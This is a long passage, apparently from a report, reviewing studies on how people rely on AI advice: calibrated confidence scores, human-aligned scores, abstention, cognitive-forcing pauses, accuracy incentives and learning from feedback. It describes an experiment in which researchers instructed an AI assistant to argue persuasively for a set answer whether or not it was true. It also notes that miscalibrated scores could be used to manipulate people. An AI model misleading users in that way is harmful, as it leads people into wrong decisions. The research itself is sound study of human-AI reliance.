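Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. A model that is right in 81 of 100 cases and shows 81% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the score which 19 recommendations are wrong. A model that shows 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

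To measure how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers again compare random pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right answer has the higher score. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published figures for language models answering factual questions mostly fall between 70% and 85%. So even a good score rates some wrong answers as confident and many right answers as doubtful.

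### When a good score raises accuracy

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations. It is confident in 60 cases and right in 95% of them. It is right in 60% of the other 40, so it gets 57 + 24 = 81 right in total. The display shows people which cases the model is confident about, and they decide the other 40 themselves. The last two columns assume that people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

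| Who decides the 40 uncertain cases | Right among the 40 | Right among all 100 | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 24 | 81 | 0% | 0% |
| People who get 70% right | 28 | 85 | 59% | 9% |
| People who get 50% right | 20 | 77 | 42% | 15% |

The display is the same in the last two rows, but it helps only people who do better than the model on cases where the model is uncertain. Such people may be uncommon, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

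People in the bottom row do no better than chance on the uncertain cases, yet their error discrimination is 27 percentage points. All of it comes from the display, which steers their overrides towards the uncertain cases, where most of the errors are. They still end up with four fewer right answers than if they had always followed the model, because they override wrong advice at only 2.8 times the rate at which they override right advice. With this model, they need 4.3 times to break even.

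On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated model's confidence in its recommendation is always at least 50%, because otherwise it would recommend the other answer. If both errors are equally serious, a low score alone is therefore never enough reason to override the model. It only shows where a person's own knowledge is most likely to justify a different answer. But uncertain predictions tended to make the radiologists described earlier less accurate.

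### Confidence scores for income predictions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, reported an early test of showing people a model's confidence. In the study, 72 online workers predicted whether people in an American census earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, they chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

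Without the confidence score, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With the score, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. This should have helped them tell right advice from wrong, though the study doesn't give separate switching rates for the two. Participants also switched more often overall when they saw the score.

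The participants' final accuracy didn't detectably change. In the high bands, they had seldom disagreed with the model, so they had little to gain from switching. In the low bands, the model was often wrong, but the participants were wrong more often. Overall, they were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model in all five bands.

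Zhang and colleagues had tried to give half the participants an advantage by pairing them with a model that didn't use marital status and pointing out that they had this extra fact. It made no significant difference, perhaps because leaving out marital status had lowered the model's accuracy by only about one point. With 36 people in each half of the comparison, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the scores.

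### Overstated and understated confidence

Real systems often state too much or too little confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to tell whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI adviser was always right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In a second experiment, another 126 people learned beforehand whether their adviser was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback during ten practice photographs.

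| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, people with the overconfident adviser adopted more advice than people with the calibrated one but gained less from it. The extra advice they accepted must have done more harm than good, which suggests that they were worse at telling right advice from wrong. People with the underconfident adviser rejected right advice more often. Only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated adviser noticed the problem.

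With the warning and the feedback, about three-quarters noticed. For people with the overconfident adviser, the warning mainly made them follow it less, so they accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and their accuracy was no better than before. They could instead have subtracted about ten points from each confidence score, but they came to doubt the adviser's answers as well as its confidence, even though the answers were as good as in the other groups.

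The warning's wording may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have overcorrected.

People sometimes make better decisions when a model's confidence scores are uncalibrated, according to a finding by Vodrahalli's team cited in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023). One possible reason is that exaggerated scores make up for people's tendency to give advice too little weight. But exaggerated scores would mislead anyone who weighed the advice properly, and Li and colleagues warn that whoever controls the scores could use them to manipulate people.

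### Scores that fit the user's own confidence

A perfectly calibrated score can still mislead people. It is correct on average over everyone who might see it, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that it may be wrong for a person who already has a view of the case.

Suppose a model sees only patients' scans. It gives a 60% chance of having a disease to 100 patients whose scans show a shadow, and a 40% chance to another 100 whose scans don't. Both figures are right on average. A doctor who knows the patients' histories is worried about half of each group.

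| Model's figure | Ill, if the doctor is worried | Ill, if she isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 40% | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

When the doctor sees a shadow and still isn't worried, she usually knows a harmless explanation for it, such as an old scar, so only 30% of those patients are ill. When there is no shadow, her lack of worry means little, and 40% are ill. The model puts patients with a shadow at 60% and those without at 40%, so among the patients she isn't worried about, the higher figure goes with the lower risk. If further tests are worthwhile above a risk of 35%, she should test those of these patients whom the model puts at 40% and skip the ones it puts at 60%. Hardly anyone would do that, because it seems irrational to worry less when the model's figure is higher.

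Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score *human-aligned* if the risk never falls when the model's score and the person's own confidence both rise or stay the same. They prove that with such a score, someone who always treats higher confidence as a stronger sign can still make the best possible decisions. One way to produce such a score is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. The software would first ask the doctor for her view, then show 90% or 30% instead of 60%, depending on her answer.

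The adjusted score already includes the doctor's opinion, so she should adopt it as is. If she combines it with her own opinion, she will count her own evidence twice.

The researchers looked for the effect of alignment in Vodrahalli's data on four tasks, where people saw a model's confidence before giving a final answer. People with advice outperformed the model only in recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. But the other results don't fit well with the idea that better alignment helps. Alignment was worst in guessing incomes, yet people scored 79.9% on the researchers' measure of separation, compared with the model's 80.0%. Alignment was much better in dating paintings, but people fell 4.7 points short of the model. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect of alignment.

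Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was wrong, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the right one at least 15 percentage points more often. A guess counted as right if it matched the more common colour in the pile, whichever card was drawn.

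Those groups had seen different cards, however, so they may have done better because their own evidence was less misleading. The fairer comparison is between two groups of about 100 people who saw cards biased in the same way. One group saw the original probabilities, and the other saw probabilities that the researchers had adjusted to each person's stated confidence. With the adjusted probabilities, people corrected about two percentage points more of their wrong guesses and kept about two points more of their right ones. The evidence is weak for the improvement on wrong guesses (odds of 2.6 to 1 that it is real) and strong for the improvement on right ones (over 100 to 1).

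If people had only followed the AI more often, they would have corrected more wrong guesses but also abandoned more right ones. Both results improved, so the adjustment seems to have helped error discrimination, though only slightly. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect further improvement over time, because perfect alignment makes the best way of using the advice easier to learn.

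### What readers infer from a language model's wording

Chatbots seldom display a probability, so readers judge an answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this, using 301 participants and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

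The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey this information. The participants' estimates separated them only 59% to 60% of the time, about as poorly as those of the people who judged used-car prices. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants also thought the models were much more accurate than they were.

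The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". These phrases and the length of the explanations both strongly affected people's estimates. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to its real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate.

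As in the income experiment, the participants had no better answer to replace one they doubted. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they overrode the model about 18% of the time. On those questions, the model was right 39% of the time and their replacements only 33%. These figures imply that they overrode roughly 22% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough for overriding to help. Outside the laboratory, readers who doubt an answer can look it up, so wording that honestly shows the model's confidence may be more useful there.

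Hedging can also reduce over-reliance when people look up facts, according to research by Kim's team cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). That alone doesn't show that hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because people who trust every answer less will also accept fewer wrong answers.

There is less evidence about expressing confidence as a number. A chatbot can write that it is 90% sure, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which such statements were less accurate than the model's internal probabilities.

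### When the model declines to advise

Developers can also have a model give no advice when its confidence is low. In the example with 100 cases, people would then have to decide the 40 uncertain ones alone, and the total would be 85 or 77 correct decisions. Showing the confidence level instead keeps the advice available to people who would do worse without it.

If a model's confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, abstaining when the score is low also withholds many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* illustrates this with a model whose score is well calibrated. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to discard over half of its right answers, which leaves it answering fewer than 40 questions in 100.

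Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI's advice when it sometimes gives none. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For some, the AI advised every time. The others read that it would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers measured how often people in both groups switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two decisions.

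| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as financial experts (top 30%) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant (p = .016), though the five-point drop in the lower row could be due to chance. Among the self-described experts, abstention seems mainly to have prevented a decline. When their first answer was poor, those who always got advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while those who experienced abstentions went from 61% to 67%.

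Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to people having less advice to evaluate, which takes less mental effort. The self-described experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, less than a sixth of the 15-point gain.

The experiment shows that adherence changed, but it can't show whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI abstained at random and its advice was never wrong, so accepting more of it could only help. The self-described experts made better final choices when the AI sometimes abstained, but so would anyone who followed a perfect adviser more often.

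The effect depended on how expert people believed they were, not on how well they did without advice. A real system that abstains when unsure will still sometimes be wrong when it does advise, and people who overestimate their expertise may then be more willing to accept its mistakes.

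## Making people think before they accept advice

A confidence score doesn't help people who accept recommendations out of habit without looking at it. *Cognitive forcing* is any procedure that makes people think about a case before they can accept the model's advice.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to have made the right one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, build on a 2003 article by the physician Pat Croskerry about clinical decisions. Medical schools can teach doctors about common reasoning errors in advance. Hospitals can also interrupt doctors while they decide, for example by requiring a checklist or a pause, or by asking them to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interruptions improved diagnoses more than teaching did.

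In the flight simulator, teaching people in advance helped more than an on-screen reminder did. That result may not apply to software that withholds the advice, because people can't ignore it the way they can ignore a reminder.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of withholding a model's advice. One is to have people answer before they see it, as in the two-step experiments described earlier. People who see advice first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. People who already have an answer will notice when the model's answer differs from theirs, and may want to know why.

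Software can also delay its advice and show a message that the model is still working. People may form their own view while they wait and then check the advice against it. The mildest procedure hides the advice until people ask for it. They may then read the explanation more carefully, and people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for.

### An experiment with meals

The experiment had 199 participants, all online workers in the United States. They looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. They had about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

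Some participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No advice | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
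| Followed wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, and the three procedures didn't differ detectably. But on meals where the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no advice. Their accuracy over all meals hardly changed and remained well below the AI's 75%. For the full answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

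Participants rated the forcing procedures as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, but neither difference was statistically significant. They didn't find the task harder. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people dislike the designs that protect them best. The stronger evidence for this is that, across all the designs with advice, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the advice was wrong.

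The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants in half by their scores. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully right answers from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoy thinking more, and from 3% to 6% in the other half, though the smaller rise may be chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mostly benefits people who already do well.

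That worry depends on which answer is counted. When only the ingredient counts, the two halves had similar gains, at 21 and 17 points. The people who enjoy thinking also had more over-reliance to reduce, since they followed 77% of wrong advice when they saw it immediately, compared with 50% in the other half. Those who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing procedures less than immediate advice, while the other half rated the two about equally.

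### Catching more errors with lower accuracy

Over-reliance will also fall if a procedure just makes people more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong.

In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, participants overrode 39% of wrong recommendations and 28% of right ones. Suppose people at an agency do the same until it introduces cognitive forcing, which raises the rates to 50% and 37%. (These two figures are invented.) The table shows the result for 400 recommendations from a model that is right 75% of the time.

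| | Before | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, of 100 | 39 | 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden, of 300 | 84 | 111 |
| Right decisions, of 400 | 255 | 239 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 60% |

Over-reliance fell from 61% to 50%, so this would look like a success in a study that reported only that measure. Error discrimination also improved slightly, from 11 to 13 points. But people made 27 more detrimental overrides and only 11 more corrective ones. As with the break-even ratio described earlier, the added corrective overrides outnumber the added detrimental ones only if the override rate rises more than three times as much for this model's wrong recommendations as for its right ones.

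Buçinca and colleagues give no table of how often people overrode right advice, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. A quarter of the scored meals came with wrong advice. Given the overall accuracy, people must have overridden about 28% of right advice when they saw it immediately and about 33% with forcing. Their overrides of wrong advice rose from 36% to 52%.

On these figures, forcing helped people tell right advice from wrong. Accuracy barely rose because people had three times as many chances to override right advice as wrong advice, and because many who overrode wrong advice gave another wrong answer. The estimate is uncertain by several points. It also counts people who never clicked the button to see the advice as having overridden it.

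### Who reads the X-ray first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of a model's opinion affected the judgments of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the model's opinion immediately. The other eight marked their own findings first, then saw the model's opinion and could change their answers. The reference diagnosis was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

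The software flagged a finding when the model's confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally likely to be real. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below. Those who read the images before seeing the flags marked 40% and 25%. The flags therefore influenced radiologists more when they saw them from the start.

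On findings they seldom disagree about, radiologists who read the images before seeing the advice overrode 66% of wrong advice and 6% of right advice, compared with 62% and 4% for those who saw the advice immediately. These differences are small for 19 people and could be chance. But the model was right 94% of the time overall. If it was equally accurate on these findings, overrides of wrong advice would have to rise by more than 31 points to make up for a two-point rise in overrides of right advice.

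Across all findings, radiologists who read first were 90% accurate and the others were 91% accurate. Earlier results with laypeople also suggest the order matters little for accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which predicting first produced a marginal gain, and one of Fogliato's own in which there was no difference.

Once radiologists had committed to an answer, they hardly ever changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and they switched to the model's answer in about 5% of the cases where it differed from theirs. When they marked a finding that the model hadn't flagged, they asked for a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the flags immediately.

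People in other experiments stick to their first answers too, though less stubbornly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answers conflicted with correct advice, they accepted the advice in only 34% of cases. A second person who settled such disagreements independently sided with the AI in 71% of cases.

Commitment probably explains only part of this gap. Everyone in the 34% group had already got the case wrong, so they may have been less able than average or misled by something in the case. Someone new to the case would be more likely to get it right, even if nobody clung to their first answer.

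Reading first didn't measurably slow the radiologists. They averaged 191 seconds per X-ray, compared with 189 for the others, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. They were less inclined to say that the AI had made them faster, however, giving an average rating of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the others. They also called the advice useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36%. Radiologists in a hospital could stop consulting a model if they see its advice only after they have done the work.

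### Later tests, including language models

Forcing people to think before they accept advice hasn't helped in every study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing procedures did not reduce how much AI recommendations biased their decisions, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Language models raise a further problem because their users often have to check a long document instead of a single recommendation. Many systems now produce a plan of the steps they propose to take. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed such plans and the accompanying drafts. Before judging a draft, one group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, a second had to consider how the result would change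 if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load, although participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds was no better and may have been worse. Ghosh and colleagues summarize the benefit as lower over-reliance, which doesn't by itself show that people judged the drafts more accurately. The same caveat applies to *Engaging with AI* (2025), where questions from the AI were among the most effective ways to stop people following wrong suggestions.

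*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. Participants received a model's advice while predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Some also received analyses written by a language model, either one at a time or all at once. Neither format significantly changed over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. Showing the analyses one at a time may have slowed people down, but reading a text requires less thought than answering a question about it.

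### Paying people to be right

People may also think harder if they have something to lose by making mistakes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of payment when declining to answer was often the best choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, and the researchers counted both as declining to answer.

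The researchers asked about details that online texts rarely mention. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose answers were almost always wrong. In the first two experiments, people without the model declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those with it declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments added payment for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the fourth and fifth experiments, every question came with a reminder of these terms. In the fifth, the AI's answer also appeared automatically.

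| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the third experiment, payment didn't detectably affect how often people declined. Payment combined with constant reminders restored about a fifth of the willingness to decline that access to the AI had removed. Payment had a larger effect on accuracy, recovering roughly a third of the loss in all three experiments. People who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often when they were paid. In the fourth experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment.

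Even so, participants in the fourth experiment lost money by following the AI. The payment rule implies that those with access to it lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for those without it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Newer models failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so it was reasonable to expect some help from an AI. The fall in right answers is harder to excuse, because people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the third experiment, the researchers also asked about confidence, which rose from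 30 to 76 out of 100 among unpaid participants.

Almost all the advice in the experiments was wrong, so overriding it more often would nearly always help. The experiments therefore can't show whether payment makes people better at recognising errors or just less willing to follow advice. The radiologists who could win a bonus for accuracy were no more accurate than the others.

### Accountable for what?

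Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow mistaken recommendations. Accountability can also do harm if people start to worry about how following a machine will look to others.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on how concern about one's image affects the use of AI advice. Participants gave an answer and could revise it if the AI disagreed, knowing that the AI was right 85% of the time. Those with reason to care about their image followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and performed worse. The answers they kept when the AI disagreed were right only about 25% of the time. They spent no more time on their revisions, so there is no sign that this concern made them think harder.

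Asking people to decide before they see advice may add to their fear of looking dependent on the software. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), which describes a similar experiment with workers, notes that this procedure shows exactly when someone adopts a recommendation, and that workers can tell their choices are being tracked. An employee with this fear then has a reason to keep a wrong first answer.

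Accountability can also make people follow more advice without choosing any better, as it seems to have done with the bail judges facing elections. An agency that wants better overrides should therefore judge staff by how their decisions turn out, not by how often they agree with the model.

### When a forced pause is worth it

A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 decisions. In the meal experiment, the forcing procedures, taken together, produced about one more right answer per 100 than immediate advice did, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

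Whether the delay helps depends heavily on how accurate the model is. By the rough estimates above, forcing gave people about 19 more right answers for every 100 wrong recommendations and about five fewer for every 100 right ones. If those rates held for other models, forcing would raise people's accuracy by about five percentage points with a model that is right 60% of the time and lower it by about four with one that is right 95% of the time. The two effects would cancel out with a model that is right about 79% of the time.

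Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective procedures only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and choosing those cases partly by the model's uncertainty. A hotline could show most scores immediately but ask the worker for her own view first when the model's uncertainty is high. She would lose less time, and the advice she had to think about would less often be right, so she would have fewer chances to reject correct advice.

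## Learning from feedback when to trust a model

A reviewer who finds out how her cases ended can learn how often the model is right overall and which kinds of case it gets wrong. Learning that the model is right less often than she thought should make her override it more readily, but it won't help her pick out the model's errors. Her error discrimination improves only when she learns which kinds of case the model gets wrong. For example, if she discovers that it often fails for families who have just moved to the county, she can look harder at those recommendations and leave the rest alone.

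### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn a model's overall quality. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant, GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

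On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. In the first two experiments, this was a question the student had been unsure about, and the assistant was right for about half of the students. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching was always a mistake. The table shows how often students switched to the assistant's answer.

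| Assistant's record | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how much students relied on it. With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that was always wrong, but 61% of the unsure students still switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

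Students' opinions of the assistant were somewhat more accurate than their behaviour. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant said incorrect things. They gave the assistant that was always right 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the right answers that contradicted their own, but 48% of the wrong ones. Yet on the fifth question they trusted the assistant that was always wrong as much as the other. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

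The students also couldn't judge an assistant by how often it agreed with them, because every assistant agreed with the student on exactly two of the first four questions. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people recognised poor advisers without feedback. In one, people estimated the dates of historical events, so they could spot a poor adviser by an obviously wrong answer, such as 1450 for the American constitution.

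With feedback, the students learned about the assistant as a whole. They couldn't have learned which types of question it got wrong, because the researchers varied accuracy between assistants but not between types of question. Feedback also didn't help them tell right advice from wrong on the fifth question. In the first experiment, they accepted 76% of the assistants' right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and their accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

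The assistant's good record even made students easier to mislead. In the third experiment, 67% of those who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer they were confident about. Only 38% did so when students had the same assistant but no feedback. Trusting the assistant was reasonable, since they had no warning that it was about to be wrong.

People's ability to tell right advice from wrong seems to have come from what they already knew. Across all the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, 77% of those who were wrong switched to the AI's answer, as did 60% of those who were right. Among people who were 50% confident, 83% of those who were wrong and 82% of those who were right switched.

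The students had only five short conversations and were not paid for accuracy, so people with more time and more at stake might learn more. On the other hand, an assistant that is always wrong is easier to recognize as unreliable than most real assistants are.

### After people see a model make mistakes

Feedback can also teach people to distrust a model they would do better to follow. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

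The mistake is easy to make at work. A reviewer who gets feedback on a model that is right 90% of the time will see it fail 20 times in 200 cases. To judge it fairly, she has to compare those errors with the ones she would have made alone, but she mostly doesn't know which those are because she followed the model.

Later work suggests the aversion is real but limited. Dietvorst and his co-authors found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people trust algorithms until they see them fail.

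Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment partly supports this. It used GPT-5, and everyone got feedback. When the AI disagreed with people on the first question, before it had any record, they switched to its answer 83% of the time. On the last question, they switched 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55% if it had been right on only two of them. When the adviser was another person, the same difference in record hardly mattered (51% and 45%).

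People held errors against the AI more than against a human adviser. But an adviser who is right half the time on two-choice questions does no better than chance, so people were right to trust the AI less. They still followed it at least as often as a human adviser with the same record. The human advisers also explained themselves poorly, which may be why a good record did little to raise trust in them.

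Feedback sometimes has little effect. In a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people made bail decisions with an algorithm's advice, and feedback on the algorithm's accuracy barely affected their decisions. They may have had little to react to, because real algorithms are much closer to what people expect than an assistant that is always wrong. Kovach and colleagues gave half of their participants details of how accurate the AI was at judging whether people were over 21. These participants changed their answers in response to its advice in much the same pattern as the others, and the pattern was the same in the early and late parts of the 160 rounds.

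### Why it takes so long to learn where a model fails

A reviewer can identify an assistant that is always wrong after four outcomes. To be correct 95% of the time, she needs about 20 outcomes to tell a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, and about 130 to tell 90% from 80%. She usually needs even longer to find out where a model fails, because she can learn how it does on one type of case only from cases of that type.

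Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but wrong half the time about families new to the county, who make up 5% of cases. (The numbers are invented.) The table shows what a reviewer can expect to see in 200 cases if she learns every outcome.

| | New families | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 | 190 |
| Errors | 5 | 15 |
| Error rate | 50% | 8% |

Anyone who saw this table would notice the pattern, but the reviewer doesn't have it. If the model were as reliable for new families as for everyone else, there would be less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of five or more errors in ten cases. The reviewer sees 20 errors spread over weeks or months, and 15 of them don't involve new families. Each family also has a size, a neighbourhood and a history, and if she considers enough such features, one of them will by chance seem to explain the errors. After 40 cases, there is still more than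 a one-in-three chance that she hasn't seen an error about a new family.

Learning the pattern also does little for her accuracy. If she responds by overriding every recommendation about new families, she corrects five errors and makes five new ones. Her error discrimination rises from zero to 22 percentage points, but her accuracy stays at 90%. If she instead judges these families herself and gets eight of the ten right, her accuracy rises to 91.5%.

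Some patterns of error are easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who learned about an AI system by working with it. They describe each system by its *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In their experiments, how well people understood the system and performed with it depended on how simple the boundary was, whether the system always failed beyond it or only sometimes, and how many features each case had. People learn most easily when the boundary is simple and the system fails every time. In the example above, "new families" is a simple description, but the model gets half of them right, and a reviewer who sees it succeed may drop a correct suspicion.

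However, even a simple tendency to err in one direction can be hard to deal with. When von Felten and colleagues had people diagnose fictitious patients, participants got better over time at relying on a model trained on balanced data, but a model trained on too many dengue cases disrupted this learning.

### Teaching people where a model fails

An agency can find such patterns much faster than any one reviewer. If 50 reviewers handle 200 cases each, the agency has records of 500 new families and 250 errors about them. It can then teach all the reviewers patterns that none of them would have noticed alone.

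Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with questions about short passages of text. They used a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Fifty online workers trained on nine questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and some similar examples, then wrote a rule for themselves about when to rely on the AI. For each of 15 new questions, they could then answer it themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

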